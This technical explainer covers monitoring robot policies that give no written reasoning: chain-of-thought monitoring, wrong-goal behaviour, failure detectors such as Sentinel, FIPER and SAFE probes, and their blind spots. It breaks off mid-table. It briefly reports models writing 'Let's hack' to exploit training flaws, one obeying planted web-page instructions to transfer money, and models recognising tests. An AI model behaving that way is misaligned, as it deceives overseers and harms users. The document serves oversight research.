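# Overseeing capable agents that produce no natural-language reasoning

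## Agents that act without stating reasons, and what an overseer loses

Overseeing an AI agent means watching what it does closely enough to stop it before it causes harm. The agent's *policy* is the trained network that maps what the agent observes to what it does next. When that network is a language model, it usually writes out some reasoning that an overseer can read before it acts. Many capable agents don't write anything, including typical robot policies, which take in camera images and output motor commands without explaining them in words.

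Researchers have tried several substitutes for stated reasons. A separate process, called a *monitor*, can raise an alarm when the agent behaves unusually. Researchers can also examine the network's internal activity, compare the agent's predicted outcome with the actual one, or run its intended actions in a learned simulation. Engineers can also build the agent so that it has to produce a plan before it acts. How useful these methods are depends on what goes wrong, and the hard case is an agent that skilfully pursues a goal nobody intended.

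### From pixels to motor commands

One popular design is the *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. The robotics company Physical Intelligence presented a current example in April 2026, and *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes it in enough detail to follow a single decision from start to finish.

The robot sends the network up to four camera views, each with as many as six earlier frames, along with its joint positions and a prompt such as "peel vegetables". A vision-language model of about four billion parameters, which began as a general model for images and text, turns these inputs into internal activations. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the action expert, uses those activations to produce an *action chunk*, a short sequence of motor commands output all at once. In π0.7 a chunk has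 50 steps.

The action expert generates the chunk using flow matching. In training, engineers take a real chunk *a* from a recorded episode and mix it with random noise *n* in proportion *t*, giving *ta* + (1 − *t*)*n*. They train the network to output the difference *a* − *n*, which is the direction from noise to action. At run time the network starts from pure noise and follows its own estimate of that direction in a few steps (five for π0.7). Between steps there is a partly denoised list of motor commands, which an overseer could print out but would see only as numbers.

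Most of the robots in these experiments take 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second of movement. The robot executes only 15 or 25 of the commands before a new chunk replaces the rest, so the network makes a new decision two or three times a second. A person or a second network can give π0.7 a text subtask as input, such as "open the fridge door", and some policies write such plans for themselves. A subtask names a step but doesn't explain why the gripper is going left, and π0.7 also runs without one.

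A *world-action model* (WAM) puts out something more. It generates its next actions together with a prediction, usually video, of what will follow. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built a WAM called DreamZero, with 14 billion parameters, on top of a network that had already learned to generate video. Leaving out the joint positions, they write what it learns as a product:

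p(video, actions | past frames, instruction) = p(video | past frames, instruction) × p(actions | past frames, video)

The first factor predicts how the scene will continue, and the second finds the movements that would make it continue that way. One network does both by denoising video and actions together. After each chunk, real camera frames replace the generated ones in its memory so that errors in the generated video don't accumulate. On ten tasks absent from its training, including untying shoelaces, DreamZero averaged 39.5 percent task progress, compared with 16.3 percent for VLAs that had been trained on thousands of hours of other robot data.

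Some world action models (WAMs) generate video of the predicted near future, which gives an overseer more to inspect than a vision-language-action model (VLA) does, but the video doesn't give a reason for the robot's actions. The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) sorts video-based WAMs into four kinds. The first generates the future explicitly, and the second generates it jointly with the actions, as DreamZero does. The third only passes a video network's internal features to the part that chooses actions, and the fourth uses video prediction as an extra exercise during training. With the last two kinds, an overseer may have nothing to watch while the robot runs.

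An agent that must act quickly leaves little time for checking its actions. A plain version of DreamZero needed 5.7 seconds to compute a chunk that covers 1.6 seconds of movement. Ye and colleagues cut this to about 150 milliseconds, or roughly seven chunks a second. A newer WAM, *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026), compresses its visual planner to a single step. Any check between image and movement has to fit into a gap like DreamZero's 150 milliseconds, which is too short for a person to read anything.

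### What a readable chain of thought provides

A *chain of thought* is text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies, universities and institutes, argues for monitoring this text. An automated monitor reads it and flags anything suspicious, and the developer can then block the action, substitute a safer one or look more closely. This lets an overseer see what a model intends before it acts. Models about to exploit a flaw in their training set-up have written "Let's hack". Another model, misled by instructions planted on a web page, wrote that it was transferring money because the website had told it to. An overseer who saw only the transfer would have had to guess why the model made it.

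An overseer can also use the reasoning text to spot a bad aim while the model still behaves well, and to find flawed tests, for example when the model has memorised the answer or recognised that it is being tested.

Korbak and colleagues attribute models' willingness to write down things that developers would penalise in an answer to how reasoning models are trained. Developers reward the final result and mostly leave the chain of thought ungraded, so no direct pressure removes the incriminating parts. Models therefore tend to think out loud, but this tendency can fade, for instance if training pressure reaches the chain of thought.

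Their stronger argument is that the model must reason in text on hard tasks. In a Transformer, the architecture of nearly all frontier systems, information passes through a fixed stack of layers each time the model produces a word. Information from a late layer can return to an early one only through the word just written, which becomes part of the next input. A long enough chain of reasoning steps must therefore pass through the text, which serves as working memory. People can understand this text by default, because the model first learned from human writing and tends to use language much as people do. If the most serious harms require long planning, some of that planning should appear in the text.

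Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring a model's written reasoning has limits. Some of the reasoning can stay in the network's internal activity while the text looks harmless, and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

The argument does not apply to a policy like π0.7. The only things fed back into the bottom of its network are partly denoised motor commands and, a moment later, new camera images, rather than text. Motor commands never had a meaning in human language that training could preserve. The premise about difficulty also fails, since the policy demonstrably does its task without text, however hard the task may look to a person.

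The absence of written reasoning supports one weak, reassuring inference. A network of fixed depth with no scratchpad cannot deliberate at great length within one decision, so π0.7 is less likely to produce an elaborate scheme than a language model that writes several pages of reasoning. But π0.7 takes in several seconds of earlier frames, and the scene itself, such as a half-laid table, shows what the robot has done so far, so a long course of action can still unfold chunk by chunk. The robot can also pursue the wrong goal without any deliberation.

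### Competent action toward the wrong goal

A robot that drops a mug because it gripped badly or misjudged the distance has failed through incompetence. This often shows in its movement, as when the arm hesitates, jerks or tries the same grasp four times. *Wrong-goal behaviour* is skilled, smooth action toward an aim that the designers did not intend, so an overseer cannot detect it from the quality of the movement.

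The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to collect a coin. The agent receives only the pixels on the screen and outputs only button presses. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right end, then moved the coin. The agent still cleared the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

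On every training level, collecting the coin and running to the right-hand end earned the same reward, so the reward didn't favour either. To find out which one the agent learned, an overseer has to test it on a level where the coin is somewhere else. The agent's "aim" here means the outcome its behaviour keeps steering toward when the situation changes, and doesn't imply an inner life.

The same thing can happen with a household robot. It might be trained on thousands of demonstrations of fetching a mug, nearly all with the mug beside the kettle, and learn to reach for that spot rather than for the mug. While the mug is there, nobody can tell the difference between the two behaviors. But if the mug is by the sink and a jar of hot cooking fat is beside the kettle, the robot picks up the jar without hesitating and carries it to the breakfast table.

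People who train VLAs are familiar with the imaginary robot's habit. Ai and colleagues note that when every recording from a particular scene shows the same task, the trained policy tends to disregard the instruction there and repeat the recorded task. In one test of this, the robot had to put the dishes in the trash and the trash in the dish bin, the reverse of every example in its data. In another, it had to carry food from the microwave to the fridge, when the data contained only the opposite trip. The company's earlier models struggled with both. π0.7 did much better, although on the fridge task it depended on a second network that generated images of what each stage should look like. Ye and colleagues saw something similar when they compared DreamZero with VLAs. The VLAs often reached for objects and tried to grasp them whatever the instruction was.

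So better training weakens the habit, but the developers already knew about these biases and could test for them. The mug beside the kettle is an example of a bias that nobody has thought of yet.

An overseer in that kitchen has four things to find out, and the checks in the coming sections differ mainly in which of them they can answer:

- Is the agent failing? By the look of the movement it isn't. The grip is firm and the carry is smooth.
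- What is it aiming at? The place beside the kettle. On most mornings this is impossible to tell apart from aiming at the mug.
- What will its action cause? A jar of hot fat will arrive at the breakfast table.
- Is there harm that the sensors do not show? The cameras record no temperature, and they miss the hand of anyone sitting outside the frame.

A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. An overseer could predict exactly where the jar will go without knowing whether anybody wanted a mug or whether the jar is hot. A written chain of thought might have named the spot beside the kettle before the arm moved. It would have helped with the aim and perhaps with the consequences, but not with the temperature.

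### Language models at the controls

Using a robot controller that emits no text is a design choice, since by late 2026 general language models, which do emit text, also control robots. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a November test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, put such models in charge of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model worked as a coding agent. For each task, it had five practice episodes, kept only the notes and code it wrote, and then faced ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes over ten tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Success varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at the toy piano, the abacus or fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor, but all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher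 in 90 episodes, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

Language models also hold the first two places in the robot index that Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports, ahead of every network designed for robots alone. Playground sells such evaluations, so it has an interest in making the race look exciting, but it also reports weak results. On the hardest tasks of one benchmark with real robots, the best language model finished one in ten, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. The undated essay *Robot-Use Agents* attributes the long pauses between commands to slow thinking and limited internet speeds. Such pauses are too long for tasks that need quick reactions, such as catching a slipping cup.

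This makes mixed designs attractive. In earlier tests by Anthropic, language models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, and did better when they supervised an already trained controller. Google DeepMind's factory trial with Mercedes-Benz divided the work similarly. It used Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls the company's most capable VLA. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a second model tracked the overall workflow while the VLA moved the arms and hands of a humanoid that sorted car parts. The pair succeeded 96 percent of the time, but DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts. *DM0* (2026) describes a single VLA that can either go straight from images to actions or write some text first and act on that.

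In a mixed design, the readable part covers what the robot is supposed to fetch, and the silent part determines how the hand gets there. The kitchen robot's error could be entirely in the silent part, even if the text about fetching the mug is sensible.

### Scoring a monitor

Most monitors score each *rollout* (one run of the policy from a starting state), and the score should be high when something is wrong. Researchers repeatedly use three measures of how well this works.

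*AUROC* is the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success. Three failed rollouts and four successful ones make twelve pairs, and a monitor that ranks nine of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The figure depends heavily on which failures are in the test. If they were all dropped mugs, an AUROC of 0.95 doesn't measure how well the monitor detects failures involving the jar.

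AUROC also doesn't determine what threshold should trigger an alarm. The *false alarm rate* is the share of successful rollouts that trigger one at a chosen threshold. When failures are rare, even a low rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. For example, if a policy fails in 10 of 1,000 rollouts, a monitor that catches 8 of those failures and has a 5 percent false alarm rate will raise about 50 false alarms. It also matters whether the rate is per rollout or per check. A monitor that checks twice a second and errs in one check out of a thousand will interrupt about 11 percent of faultless one-minute rollouts, if its errors are independent.

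Korbak and colleagues point out that an overseer can tolerate many false alarms when the model can easily try again. A robot policy can sample a new chunk of actions from fresh noise in a fraction of a second, provided that the arm hasn't moved yet. Resampling helps when the chunk is clumsy, but it probably helps very little when the goal is wrong, because the next chunk will pursue the same goal.

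*Conformal calibration* is a way to choose the threshold with a guaranteed limit on the false-alarm rate. The overseer sorts the scores of *n* held-out successful rollouts from smallest to largest and sets the threshold to the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the target false-alarm rate. With 99 rollouts and a target of 5 percent, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. A new successful rollout's score will then exceed the threshold with a probability of at most α, averaged over the possible calibration sets.

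The guarantee holds only if new rollouts resemble the old ones, and rearranging the kitchen can make them differ. It also covers only false alarms. Calibrating a monitor on successes doesn't guarantee how many failures it will catch, and the overseer would need a stock of failures of the right kind to get that guarantee. On the morning with the jar, the arm moves as it did in the calibration runs, so the score from a monitor that checks only movement stays below the threshold.

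## Detecting unusual actions and observations

The simplest monitors use only the camera images that go into the policy and the action chunks that come out. They raise an alarm when either no longer resembles what the overseer recorded while the policy was working well. Most of them need no examples of failure, which is a large practical advantage because failures are hard to collect on a real robot and no collection covers everything that can go wrong.

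### Agreement between successive chunks

Half of Sentinel, a monitor that Agia, Sinha and colleagues introduced in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), checks whether a policy's consecutive plans agree where they overlap. For example, a policy might output commands in chunks of 16 and execute eight before taking a new observation. It therefore plans the other eight steps twice, at the end of the old chunk and at the start of the new one. If the two versions keep disagreeing, something has probably gone wrong.

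Comparing two single chunks would mislead. These policies generate every chunk from fresh noise, so with an obstacle ahead one chunk may pass it on the left and the next on the right, and either would be fine. Sentinel therefore draws a whole batch of chunks at each decision and compares the batches. Write *P* for the old batch's commands over the shared stretch of time and *Q* for the new batch's commands over the same stretch. One distance that Agia and colleagues use is the maximum mean discrepancy, which in its squared form is

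D(P, Q) = average s(p, p′) + average s(q, q′) − 2 × average s(p, q)

Here *s* is close to 1 for two nearly identical command sequences and close to 0 for two very different ones. If half the sequences in each batch go left and half go right, all three averages are about 0.5 and the distance is about 0. If every sequence in the old batch goes left and every one in the new batch goes right, the distance is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2.

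Sentinel adds these distances up over the run so far, where *k* is the number of commands the robot executes from each chunk:

η(t) = D(P₀, Qₖ) + D(Pₖ, Q₂ₖ) + … + D(Pₜ₋ₖ, Qₜ)

The alarm goes off when the running total passes a threshold, which the overseer sets conformally at the 95th percentile of the final totals from successful runs. A running total can detect mild but persistent jitter that a check on single steps would miss.

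Agia and colleagues tested the consistency check on diffusion policies, which generate action chunks by removing noise, much as π0.7 does. In simulation, a policy controlled two mobile arms to close a box. It succeeded 91 percent of the time with familiar boxes and 41 percent with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Across both conditions, the check caught 99 percent of the failures and raised false alarms on 6 percent of the successes. With the unfamiliar boxes, its alarm came 14.7 seconds into the run on average. They also tested a version that used a different distance measure on a real robot that pushed a chair under a table. In ten successful and ten failed runs, this version caught eight failures and raised one false alarm. Its alarms came after about ten seconds on average.

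Researchers disagree about how much overhead the batch adds. Agia and colleagues call it negligible, but a team at the Toyota Research Institute measured 1.45 seconds per decision when it ran the same check with 256 sampled chunks, which is too slow for a policy that makes several decisions a second.

### Steady progress toward nothing

A policy can also act consistently throughout a task and still fail. It may stall, drift away from the table, or put the object down in the wrong place. When Agia and colleagues changed the test conditions so that most failures were of this kind, the consistency check caught only 44 percent of them.

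The other half of Sentinel is meant for these cases. It is a vision-language model (GPT-4o or Claude in the tests) that receives a description of the task, the video so far, the time elapsed and the time allowed. It reasons in text, then gives a verdict of "ok" or "failure". Together, the two halves detected 93 percent of the consistent failures, with a 7 percent increase in the false alarm rate. In the chair test, they detected all ten failures with one false alarm.

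The judge model needed the video, because it labelled every run in the box task a failure when it saw only a single image. It took 14 seconds on average to respond. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because a stalled robot is rarely an emergency, but a robot steadily carrying the wrong object might be. The judge writes readable reasons for its verdict, but these don't reveal why the policy moved the arm.

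### Unfamiliar observations

Other monitors check the policy's observations. If an observation is unlike those from the policy's successful runs, the policy may be about to fail. The overseer therefore needs a score that is low for familiar observations and high for unfamiliar ones, but has only familiar observations from which to build it.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, compute a novelty score with two small networks. The first has random weights that stay frozen, so it turns each observation into an arbitrary list of numbers. They train the second to reproduce those lists, using only observations from successful runs. Its error is usually larger on scenes unlike those in its training data, so the size of the error serves as the novelty score. Both networks take their input from the policy's own image encoder, the part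 that compresses a picture into a latent, so this monitor needs some access to the policy's internals.

FIPER combines a novelty score with a measure of indecision. To measure indecision, it samples a batch of action chunks, sorts the gripper positions planned for each moment into small cells of space, and computes the entropy −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of samples in a cell. With 32 samples, the entropy is 1 bit if 16 fall in one cell on the left and 16 in one cell on the right, and 5 bits if every sample falls in a different cell. Variance would not distinguish these cases, because a clean choice between left and right also spreads the samples widely. FIPER sums each score over a sliding window and raises an alarm only when both sums are too high.

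The tests covered five tasks and 1,540 rollouts, 1,500 of them simulated. The policies were again diffusion and flow-matching models trained for a single task. Averaged over the tasks, FIPER caught 91 percent of failures, at 30 percent of the maximum episode length, but it also flagged 35 percent of the successful runs. A stricter threshold cut false alarms to 16 percent, but detection fell to 72 percent and the average alarm came later, at 47 percent of the maximum length. Requiring both signals greatly reduced false alarms. When Römer and colleagues let either signal trigger the alarm at the looser threshold, they caught every failure but also flagged 95 percent of the successful runs.

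The looser threshold, which gives the headline figures, is the only setting without a conformal guarantee. Even with the stricter threshold, Römer and colleagues got an average false alarm rate of 16 percent across targets of 1 to 10 percent. The rate probably exceeded the targets because about 70 percent of the test runs came from deliberately altered scenes, with blocks of new sizes or a rope twisted about its own axis.

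*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, by the Toyota team of Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), presents a monitor called FAIL-Detect. It works best with a network trained by flow matching to turn observations from successful runs into Gaussian noise. The network maps unfamiliar observations farther from the centre of the noise distribution than familiar ones, so the squared distance from the centre serves as the novelty score. The threshold varies with time because a score that is normal at the start of a task may be abnormal halfway through. Scoring takes about 0.04 seconds per decision.

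FAIL-Detect reached about 76 percent balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs it did not flag) in 2,000 simulated rollouts, and about 74 percent in 50 rollouts on real two-armed robots folding a towel or wiping up a spill. Both figures use the best of several candidate scores in each setting, so a developer who had to choose a score beforehand should expect somewhat lower accuracy. On average, the fastest detections came before a successful run would have finished.

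Xu and colleagues also tested the monitor on real robots in altered scenes, using thresholds calibrated under familiar conditions. They either crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or used a green towel when the training data had only white and grey ones. With most of the scores, the monitor flagged most of the runs, including successful ones. Some of these successful runs were slow and jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest that perhaps those should count as failures. They responded to the excess flags by recalibrating on successful runs from the new scene, which requires collecting those runs first.

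### Signals in the motor commands

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only the chunks that the policy already outputs, without images or extra sampling. It computes two numbers from each chunk. The first is the average squared difference between the old and new versions of the overlapping commands, which is similar to Sentinel's distance but takes less compute. The second is the overall size of the chunk, √(Σ command²), included because oversized corrections often come before a failure. A network of about 24,000 parameters starts from a numerical summary of the task description, takes both numbers and the time elapsed as input, and outputs a probability of failure. This takes about 3 milliseconds. Unlike the monitors above, ActProbe needs labelled failures as well as successes for training, with 50 episodes per task.

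Huang and colleagues tested ActProbe in simulation on four VLAs (OpenVLA, π0, π0.5 and GR00T). Using only the first quarter of each rollout, it averaged an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.71 for the best version of SAFE, a detector that reads the policy's internal activity. On tasks absent from its training, ActProbe scored between 0.71 and 0.76. It did much worse on a real humanoid. Counting an alarm on a failure or no alarm on a success as correct, it was right in six of 12 rollouts with a pear and five of 12 with a milk carton, where random guessing would average six. The other detectors did even worse.

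How useful a signal is depends on how the policy generates its commands. In *How VLAs Fail Differently*, Gupta (2026) ran three policies through 450 simulated episodes and scored several measures on a subset of them. The best predictor of failure was how often a command switches between positive and negative, a sign of dithering, with AUROCs of 0.93, 0.79 and 0.91 on the three policies. Jerkiness scored 0.88 on a policy that picks its actions from a fixed codebook, but only 0.41 on a diffusion policy, whose movements are smooth whether or not they work. Speed-limit violations, the check Gupta finds most often in deployment code, scored 0.69, 0.52 and 0.41. On the diffusion policy, runs with more violations were slightly more likely to succeed because successful runs involved larger, more decisive movements. All these measures cover whole episodes, so they give no advance warning of failure.

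For use during a run, Gupta's toolkit accumulates small surprises with a CUSUM (cumulative sum) statistic, a method from 1950s industrial inspection. At every step the monitor computes a p-value, roughly the share of calibration data that looked at least as odd as the present action. Then it updates

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + 1[p(t) < α] − α)

The bracket equals 1 when the p-value is below α and 0 otherwise. An alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a chosen threshold *h*. With α = 0.05, a surprising step adds 0.95 to *S* and an ordinary one subtracts 0.05, but *S* never falls below zero. If *h* is 2 and every fifth step is surprising, starting with the first, *S* is 0.95 after step 1, falls to 0.75 by step 5, rises to 1.70 at step 6, and passes 2 at step 11, raising an alarm that no single step would have justified.

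In normal operation, one step in 20 is surprising by construction, and the rule subtracts exactly that rate. The sum therefore has no steady tendency to return to zero, and if the robot runs long enough, the sum will exceed any fixed *h* and trigger a false alarm. A larger *h* makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. Gupta reports no detection rate for the CUSUM alarm itself.

### An observer outside the robot

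In September 2026, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues at Siemens presented *RoboMonitor*, a monitor with no connection to the policy. It receives the task instruction and camera images, and outputs the current phase of the task, the probability of failure and the probability that the task is complete. They start from a vision-language model with four billion parameters and first train its visual part on 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings to predict what the cameras will record next, given the robot's commands. They then fine-tune the whole monitor on a small set of episodes in which people have marked the phases, failures and completions.

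Ajith and colleagues tested the method in two settings with 40 trials each. On a pair of real robot arms packing reels into a tote, it detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of those. In a simulated tool-sorting task, it detected 11 of 12 failures, and the robot recovered from all 11. It never triggered an unnecessary recovery, which is a good result, although zero in 40 trials is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 percent per trial. One check takes around 0.2 seconds, far less than GPT-4o needed in 2024. They report how many failures the method detected, but not how soon after each mistake it detected them.

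Training on more labelled episodes made failure detection much better. On a harder recorded benchmark, its average precision (a measure of how well the monitor ranks failing moments above normal ones) rose from 46 percent with 52 labelled episodes to 72 percent with 100.

### How much a clock could do

Many of the detection rates above may be misleading, because in most of these tests a successful run ends when the robot finishes the task, while a failed run continues to the time limit. A detector that ignores the robot and raises an alarm after a fixed number of steps will therefore flag nearly all the failures and few of the successes.

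Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, tested such a clock under the same calibration and alarm rules as the published monitors. On four of FIPER's five tasks, it matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy. On the task of pushing a T-shaped block, the clock scored 0.97 and FIPER 0.71. Under Sentinel's rule, the clock scored 0.89 to 1.00, and no version of Sentinel's consistency check or its vision-language judge was reliably better. To confirm the cause, they ran 816 new episodes with one frozen VLA and changed only whether successful runs stopped at success. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.50 when those runs continued past success and 0.97 when they stopped.

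Sentinel's running total is especially exposed to this, because a sum of distances grows with time whatever the robot does. Römer and colleagues had noticed this problem, so they used a sliding window in FIPER. The window helped, and on a measure that gives less credit to late alarms, the clock never significantly beat FIPER.

A fairer comparison includes only the runs still going at a given moment, so a detector that uses only elapsed time scores 0.50. A quarter of the way to the time limit, FIPER's balanced accuracy was between 0.53 and 0.67 on the four tasks with enough data, and Sentinel's consistency check scored between 0.49 and 0.63 on the block-pushing runs. Some tasks therefore show an early signal, but it is much weaker than the headline figures. Li and colleagues consider useful early warning still unproven. ActProbe's first-quarter scores may have a milder version of the same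 flaw, because a quarter of a long failed run is longer than a quarter of a short successful one.

### When failures are rare

Test sets also contain far more failures than a working robot should produce. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of failures and has a 5 percent false alarm rate. In a test where 500 of 1,000 episodes fail, it raises 450 true alarms and 25 false ones, so about 95 percent of its alarms are correct.

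If a robot fails in 20 of 1,000 episodes, a detector with a 90 percent detection rate and a 5 percent false alarm rate would raise 18 true alarms and 49 false ones, so only about one alarm in four would be real. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 1.8 percent. FIPER's average rates, 91 percent detection and 35 percent false alarms, would give about 18 true alarms and 343 false ones. Its stricter setting would give about 14 true alarms and 157 false ones.

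Whether this is tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the robot just pauses and takes another look, 49 unnecessary pauses in 1,000 episodes do little harm. If each alarm brings a person into the kitchen, that person will probably start responding more slowly and may eventually stop coming. The two missed failures may also be the ones that look most like success.

### The jar beside the kettle

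The kitchen robot has learned to reach for the spot beside the kettle, but a jar of hot fat is now there. Successive action chunks agree, so Sentinel's total stays low. The sampled chunks all move toward the same place, so the entropy is also low. The commands are moderate in size and don't keep changing direction.

A better network wouldn't fix this. If reaching for the spot produces the same distribution of commands whether a mug or a jar is there, any score computed from the commands alone will also have the same distribution in both cases. A threshold that gives false alarms on 5 percent of mornings with the mug will give alarms on 5 percent of mornings with the jar, and the AUROC will be 0.5. In reality a jar is heavier and wider than a mug, so the grip would differ a little and the monitor might do slightly better than chance. Gupta reaches the same conclusion about valid movements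 toward a wrong target. Whether an action is correct depends on the action, the scene and the instruction together, so it can't be determined by a monitor that receives only the action.

These monitors define normal as whatever the policy did in runs that somebody labelled successful, so competent pursuit of the wrong goal is not an anomaly by their definition. In all those runs, the robot reached for the spot beside the kettle and found a mug there, so reaching for that spot counts as normal.

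The cameras do record the jar, so a novelty score might rise, but it would also rise for a new tea towel. In Sentinel's box-closing test, the monitors that compared images with past successes flagged every successful run with an unfamiliar box. Conversely, if the jar was somewhere on the worktop during calibration, the scene may look ordinary. FIPER would also suppress the alarm because the robot is acting decisively, a rule that prevents many false alarms elsewhere. And because FIPER measures novelty through the policy's own encoder, it may barely register the difference between mugs and jars if the policy never had to tell them apart.

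Calibration doesn't solve this problem, because moving the mug to the sink voids the conformal guarantee. In Xu and colleagues' towel tests, the same problem caused many false alarms, which an overseer could at least notice. With the jar, the monitor would raise no alarm. The household could recalibrate after each rearrangement, but it would need a new set of good runs every time, and the new threshold would not change the AUROC of a monitor that reads only commands.

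### What progress judges and rules have to know

The best reply is that some of these monitors compare the scene with the instruction. A vision-language judge told to watch for "bring the mug to the breakfast table" could detect that the gripper is holding a jar. The argument about commands doesn't apply to this judge, because it has both the scene and the instruction. If it ran as fast as RoboMonitor, it could stop the arm well before the jar reached the table.

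This catches some of what the other monitors miss, but it depends on what people supply in advance. Sentinel's judge needs an accurate description of the task and a time limit. RoboMonitor needs a list of phases and labelled episodes, including failures. In its tool-sorting task the phases are picking, transporting and placing, and a jar taken to the breakfast table would pass through all of them in the right order. The failure output would probably respond only if the labelled episodes included some with the wrong object. If the instruction were only "clear the space by the kettle", the jar would be the right object, and Sentinel's judge would have no reason to raise an alarm unless it could tell that the fat was hot.

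The judge also gets its clearest evidence after the gripper has closed, so some newer monitors, such as the one in *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026), forecast an action's consequences before the robot acts.

Task-specific rules have a similar limit. Gupta's toolkit clips commands that exceed set joint positions and speeds, which did not significantly reduce task success. It caught 4,758 speed violations on the two-armed robot, but the number of violations in an episode was almost no help in predicting whether the robot would fail. A more specific rule, that the gripper may lift only what a separate classifier recognises as a mug, would prevent the harm in the breakfast table example. So would a ban on carrying hot liquids, if the robot had a temperature sensor. But someone has to write each rule before the robot needs it.

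After a failure, developers can at least look for the source. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a dissertation that also covers Sentinel, traces a policy's successes and failures to the training demonstrations that most influenced them. One of its test settings involves misleading correlations in the demonstrations. For the kitchen robot, such a search might find the thousands of recordings with the mug beside the kettle.

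## Failure detectors trained on the policy's internal activity

A VLA computes thousands of numbers between the camera image and the motor command, and these combine the scene, the instruction and the position of the arm. A monitor with access to these numbers has more information than one that gets only the commands, which can be the same for a mug and a jar. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read one fact from a network's internal activity, which in this work is nearly always whether the current attempt will fail.

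### How to build a probe

Developers run the policy many times and save one layer's activations at every decision. The policy computes these activations anyway, so saving them adds little work. A person or a simulator then marks each rollout as a success or a failure. The developers train a small network, called a probe, to turn the saved activations into a score that is high for failed runs and low for successful ones. They set an alarm threshold using successful rollouts that they kept out of training. The probe then runs beside the unchanged policy, and the first score above the threshold triggers the alarm.

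The simplest probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). For example, with activations of 2 and −1, weights of 0.5 and −1, and a constant of −1, the total is 1 and the score is 0.73. A real probe does the same with thousands of activations.

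### SAFE

Most earlier failure detectors needed separate training for each task, which is impractical for a policy that people may ask to do something new each day. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained one detector on several tasks and tested it on other tasks.

SAFE takes activations from the last hidden layer. In OpenVLA and π0-FAST, which generate actions one symbol at a time, this is the layer just before the network picks a symbol. In π0, it is the layer just before the network outputs the flow-matching direction. One decision yields several lists of activations, such as one per symbol. Gu and colleagues reduce them to a single list *e* by taking the first, the last or the average, whichever worked best on held-out runs of the training tasks.

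They built the detector in two forms. SAFE-MLP passes each *e* through a plain two-layer network *g* and adds up the results:

s(t) = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the score *s*(*t*) after *t* decisions lies between 0 and *t*. The training loss sums *t* − *s*(*t*) over every moment of a failed run and *s*(*t*) over every moment of a successful one. This pushes each term toward 1 in failed runs and toward 0 in successful ones.

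SAFE-LSTM uses a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the rollout from one decision to the next, and outputs a score *s*(*t*) between 0 and 1. The loss is −log *s*(*t*) at each moment of a failed run and −log(1 − *s*(*t*)) at each moment of a successful one, so it is much larger for a confident mistake than for an undecided score. In a failed run, a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3, while a score of 0.5 gives 0.7. Either form of SAFE trains in under a minute once the rollouts have been collected, and adds less than a millisecond per decision.

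SAFE's alarm threshold varies over the run, like FAIL-Detect's. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, use the same kind of conformal calibration and write out the steps. They divide the successful calibration runs into two groups. From the first group they compute the average score μ(t) at each moment and a spread w(t), the largest departure from that average once they have set aside outlying runs. For each run *j* in the second group they find its worst moment, measured in units of the spread:

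Dⱼ = the largest value over the run of (sⱼ(t) − μ(t)) / w(t)

They then choose *h* so that a share 1 − α of these values are at or below it, and set the threshold at μ(t) + *h* × w(t). If successful runs average 0.2 at some moment with a spread of 0.1, and *h* is 1.5, the alarm goes off above 0.35. If the average later rises to 0.3 and the spread to 0.2, it goes off above 0.6. The limit α on false alarms then applies to the whole run, as long as new runs resemble the calibration runs.

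Gu and colleagues tested SAFE in two simulators and on a real arm. LIBERO-10 has ten long household tasks, and they ran each 50 times and held out three tasks from training. SimplerEnv has four tasks for each of two robots, with one held out. On the real arm they collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks and held out three. The AUROCs are averages over several random choices of the held-out tasks:

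| Policy and test | MLP, seen tasks | MLP, unseen tasks | LSTM, seen tasks | LSTM, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
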